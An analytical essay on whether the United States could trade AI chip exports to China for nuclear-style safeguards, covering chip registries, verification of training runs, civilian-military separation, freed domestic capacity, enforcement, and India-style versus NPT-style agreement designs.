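Satellites can help with the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the site's cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 MW. Epoch AI puts the site at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But it holds only about 9% of the computing power that Huawei produces in a year, so most of the company's chips must be elsewhere.

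Smaller sites attract less attention. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 10 MW, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Thermal imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Power data can therefore help check a chip registry but would be a poor replacement for it.

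### A material balance for training runs

Counting training runs comes closest to measuring what governments worry about. A data centre would log the work its chips did, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work on computers that both governments trust. The inspectors would then subtract the verified work from the total the chips could have done. This is the same calculation as the material balance at a reprocessing plant, and small errors matter for the same reason.

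Suppose that China has one million chips as fast as an H100, and that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

Chip-hours in a year: 1 million × 8,760 = 8.76 billion

Operations in one chip-hour: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸

Work done in 1% of the chip-hours: 87.6 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = about 1.3 × 10²⁶

An error of 1% is therefore larger than a whole training run at Belfield's threshold. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an error of 0.1% would be larger than a training run at that threshold.

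Small diversions matter less for chips than for plutonium. Someone who stole a few grams of plutonium from each batch could collect enough for a bomb, but a few spare minutes on each of a million scattered chips are very hard to combine into one training run. A cheat would need thousands of chips working together for months. If those chips were missing from the registry, an accurate count would reveal it, and if they were in a declared data centre, the discrepancy there would be far more than 1%. Better methods for training across many sites would weaken this protection, and Scher and Thiergart already regard verifying training limits as difficult.

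Physically limiting the connections between chips would reduce the need to inspect code. Inspectors could divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could still use a finished model to answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. It could work on Chinese chips as well as American ones, because the restriction is in the network around them.

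### The cost to secrecy

Governments have accepted revealing inspections before. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. A list of data centres is a modest request by comparison. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no more than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

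Baker found no known major failure by the strongest monitoring system in each of three fields: non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and nuclear test bans. This record is encouraging, but it rests on few attempts to cheat and would not include undetected violations. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret sites. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly when they want to.

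Checking what a chip is doing is much more sensitive than checking where it is, because inspectors might learn about the models, data or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six independent ways to verify the large-scale use of chips:

- security features inside the chip
- devices that intercept data moving between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
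- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can choose loyal staff and punish their families. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done. One advantage of interception devices and sensors for this exchange is that engineers could add some versions to existing chips, including Chinese ones.

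*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many sites becomes nearly as efficient as training at one. States would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate computing facility that all parties had checked. China would have to help design both, because otherwise it would have no reason to trust them.

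The second premise therefore holds for counting declared chips, which inspectors could start soon and which reveals little, but not yet for limiting what the chips do.

### Separating civilian from military computing

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that two properties make a dual-use technology hard to control by agreement. The first is that its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors need more intrusive access to tell them apart. The second is that the armed forces and the economy both depend on it heavily, so inspections expose more secrets. AI computing has both properties. Reactors are somewhat easier to control because making weapons-grade plutonium requires removing the fuel early, which inspectors can notice.

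China's infrastructure is also moving away from separating civilian and military computing. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the government launched a network in 2022 to pool computing power across the country, much like an electrical grid, and planned to concentrate 60% of the capacity in national hubs. A list of civilian data centres would be little help in identifying military use if users anywhere on such a network could send work to the listed sites.

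Governments could separate civilian from military computing by site, as India did with its reactors, and inspect the work at civilian sites. But AI models, unlike nuclear material, can be copied from a civilian site to a military one. India's agreement with the IAEA keeps safeguards on plutonium after it leaves a listed reactor, and each kilogram can be in only one place. A company could train a model on safeguarded American chips and copy it in an afternoon to a military data centre full of Chinese chips, without the American chips ever doing military work.

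To prevent this, inspectors would have to make sure that a model's weights never left the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest this kind of security for monitoring models in use. Leading Chinese developers commonly publish their weights for anyone to download, including the army, and this security would rule that out.

Regulating AI-enabled weapons directly is no easier. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of such rules as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. So a chip agreement that depends on separating civilian from military AI is likely to fail. A rule that applies to every large training run, whoever orders it, doesn't require that separation. It could cover dangers that worry both governments, such as models that help terrorists, but it would do little to limit the military use of smaller models.

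### Freed capacity with chips

Imports can help a military programme even if every imported chip stays at its declared site, as was true in principle of India's uranium imports. Suppose Chinese factories make 1.0 million AI chips in a year, and civilian users need at least 0.8 million. The military wants 0.5 million but gets only the remaining 0.2 million.

The United States then sells China 0.4 million chips for civilian use and places them under IAEA-style safeguards:

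Civilian need for domestic chips: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 million

Domestic chips available to others: 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 million

The military takes the 500,000 chips it wanted and civilians get the remaining 100,000 as extras, while inspectors find every American chip where it should be.

To hold the military to 0.2 million chips, the agreement must also put the other 0.8 million domestic chips under safeguards. If inspectors cover only 0.5 million, the military can still use the remaining 0.5 million, which is all it wanted. Safeguards therefore limit the military only once they cover more than half a million domestic chips, and each additional chip covered then reduces the number it can use.

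The example assumes that all the chips are equally good, that the military can use any domestic chip, and that civilians get chips before the military does. It also leaves out older chips, smuggling and rented computing. The results depend heavily on the numbers, which the table gives in millions of chips.

| Change to the example | Military chips without imports | Military chips with imports | Domestic chips under safeguards to hold the military to 0.2 |
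|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Imports are 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Domestic output is 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Civilians use the imports in addition to 0.8 domestic chips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The military comes first in the queue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Faster imported chips free more domestic ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Huawei chip of 2026 is 59% as fast as an H100, and the H200 is at least as fast as the H100. One H200 can therefore replace about 1.7 Huawei chips, so about 180,000 imported H200s would be enough to free the 300,000 domestic chips that the military lacks in the example.

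The last two rows of the table are probably closest to China's position. Civilian demand exceeds supply, so companies would use many of the imports to expand. China's government can tell private companies which chips to buy, so it can presumably give the military priority when chips are scarce, as India did with uranium for its weapons reactors. In that case, the imports would relieve a civilian shortage without giving the military more chips than before.

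Imports on the scale that Washington has considered could still free many Chinese-made chips for military use. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, which would equal Huawei's entire output for the year if each matched an H100. Beijing would then have a great deal of freedom to choose who uses the Chinese-made chips. The army may benefit more, however, from copying the models that civilians train on the imported chips. The release of domestic chips for military use is a serious problem for any agreement that promises to limit how many chips the Chinese military has, but a weaker objection to one that only regulates large training runs.

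### Punishing a breach after delivery

A reactor stops when its fuel runs out, but a chip keeps working after the seller stops deliveries. A cut-off would therefore leave China with the chips it had already installed, but without access to the next generation. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI expects the company's yearly output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Even if none of them broke, the 900,000 approved chips would equal about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and less than 1% in 2028.

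This kind of penalty works slowly, and it matters most to a state that wants to keep up with the leaders. It does little to stop a state that already has enough chips for a particular military project. Remote disabling would be faster, but a Chinese buyer would fear that Washington might use it in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any disabling.

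High-bandwidth memory (HBM) resembles reactor fuel more closely than finished chips do, because Huawei needs more of it for every chip it makes. A cut-off would soon reduce production unless Huawei had a reserve. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the American export controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million chips, and this reserve is only now running out. An agreement could limit such stockpiles. But imported HBM would also free Chinese HBM for military chips. Chinese production is growing too, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028. The United States would also need South Korea's agreement to make or withdraw the offer.

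Chipmaking machines would be the most valuable offer. Without better lithography machines, SMIC is unlikely to make chips more advanced than the 5-nanometre class this decade. Analysts in the 聯合新聞網 article think China needs at least ten years to match existing extreme-ultraviolet machines. But the supplier would lose most of its leverage once it delivered the machines. It could withhold spare parts and maintenance, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned, as they did with the Westinghouse reactor.

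Supplying machines would also raise China's output. In the example above, doubling production means that inspectors have to cover 1.8 million domestic chips instead of 0.8 million. But it would also give the supplier a good reason to ask for inspectors in Chinese factories, which supplying finished chips would not. India's safeguards agreement covers nuclear material made with imported equipment, and the same rule would cover every chip made with an imported machine.

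Washington can currently afford to stop chip sales because demand is high. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented chips might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. Reactor companies usually worry more about losing a sale because they compete for a few large contracts. Stopping chip sales could do more financial harm if demand for AI chips falls.

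The threat of cutting off supply is weaker against China. China turned away most of the H200s, so the United States cannot punish it by withholding those chips. China can also retaliate by restricting its mineral exports. In under two years, the United States has banned the H20, approved the H200 and restricted chip rentals, so China has little reason to believe that complying with an agreement would secure its supply.

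An international agency would not solve the enforcement problem. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council but cannot impose a penalty. China and the United States can each veto a penalty in the Council. Any punishment would have to come from the suppliers, who would need to agree on it before they sold any chips.

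### Listed data centres or all advanced chips

A chip agreement could follow India's deal or the NPT. In an India-style deal, China would choose which data centres could receive American chips and would open only those to inspectors. In an NPT-style deal, it would register every advanced chip in the country, including those it made itself, and accept checks on factories and undeclared sites. It could still keep a fixed number of chips for military use, such as the 0.2 million in the example. The NPT bars non-nuclear-weapon states from having nuclear weapons but lets China keep its own, and China is unlikely to accept a chip agreement without a military allowance.

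| Premise | India-style: listed data centres | NPT-style: all advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| China wants the offer enough | Possible, if the chips are better than the H200 | Doubtful, even for HBM or chipmaking machines |
| Others can verify the limit | Chip counts at listed sites could start soon | Also needs access to factories and hidden sites |
| Civilian and military computing are separable | China draws the line, and models can cross it | Can limit military chips, but models still cross |
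| Imports free little capacity | No limit on domestic chips | The military allowance limits it |
| The supplier can punish a breach | Slowly, by ending supply | Slowly, while China keeps its own factories |

The history of nuclear safeguards supports starting with listed data centres. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones, and that safeguards covered research reactors before they covered whole countries. India also added reactors that it had not promised to list. Inspectors would gain practice, and the two governments could test monitoring devices where little was at stake. China would have to reveal few secrets, which makes this the easier design to negotiate.

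The India-style design, however, would do almost nothing to limit China's military. China would list the sites its army needed least, and the army could still use every unlisted chip. The design's value depends on whether it leads to a stronger agreement. If the United States sold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips under such a deal, it would be making a very large concession in return for practice with safeguards.

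Only an NPT-style deal could limit the total. Its supporters can also argue for trying now, because China is running out of foreign HBM, SMIC makes most of the country's advanced chips, and China may have far more capacity by 2030. Inspectors at a few factories could count chips as they were made, which is much easier than searching the country for them later. The registry would not have to show whether a company's work was civilian, because the limit would apply to the chips in military hands.

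Some chip factories may already be hard to account for. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear. An agreement would need to give inspectors access to undeclared sites in China, but in 1985 China refused inspections even of imported American reactors. China would almost certainly demand the same access to American factories and data centres. The exchange would then become mutual arms control, with chips as an added incentive, and the American government and AI companies would have to accept inspections they have not had to consider so far.

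The best argument against making an offer is that the United States is already far ahead without one. Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold Huawei to less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11%. The chips that Washington approved for sale in early 2026 could have matched Huawei's output for the whole year. A large sale now would give up part of this lead in exchange for a promise about how Chinese data centres use the chips, which nobody can yet verify.

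Withholding chips also has drawbacks, because it gives outsiders no right to see Chinese data centres and strengthens Beijing's case for doing without American technology. Bernstein, a research firm cited in the 聯合新聞網 article, put China's AI computing power at 14% of America's in 2025, so the controls have not kept China out of advanced AI. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how chips are used could eventually replace blanket export bans, which would let American companies sell more while protecting national security.

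For the next few years, the case against making a large offer is the strongest of the three. A small India-style pilot would be worthwhile if it were meant to test inspections and involved too few chips to matter militarily. An NPT-style deal would have to wait for methods that do not exist yet, and both governments would have to start developing them before knowing whether they would ever sign.
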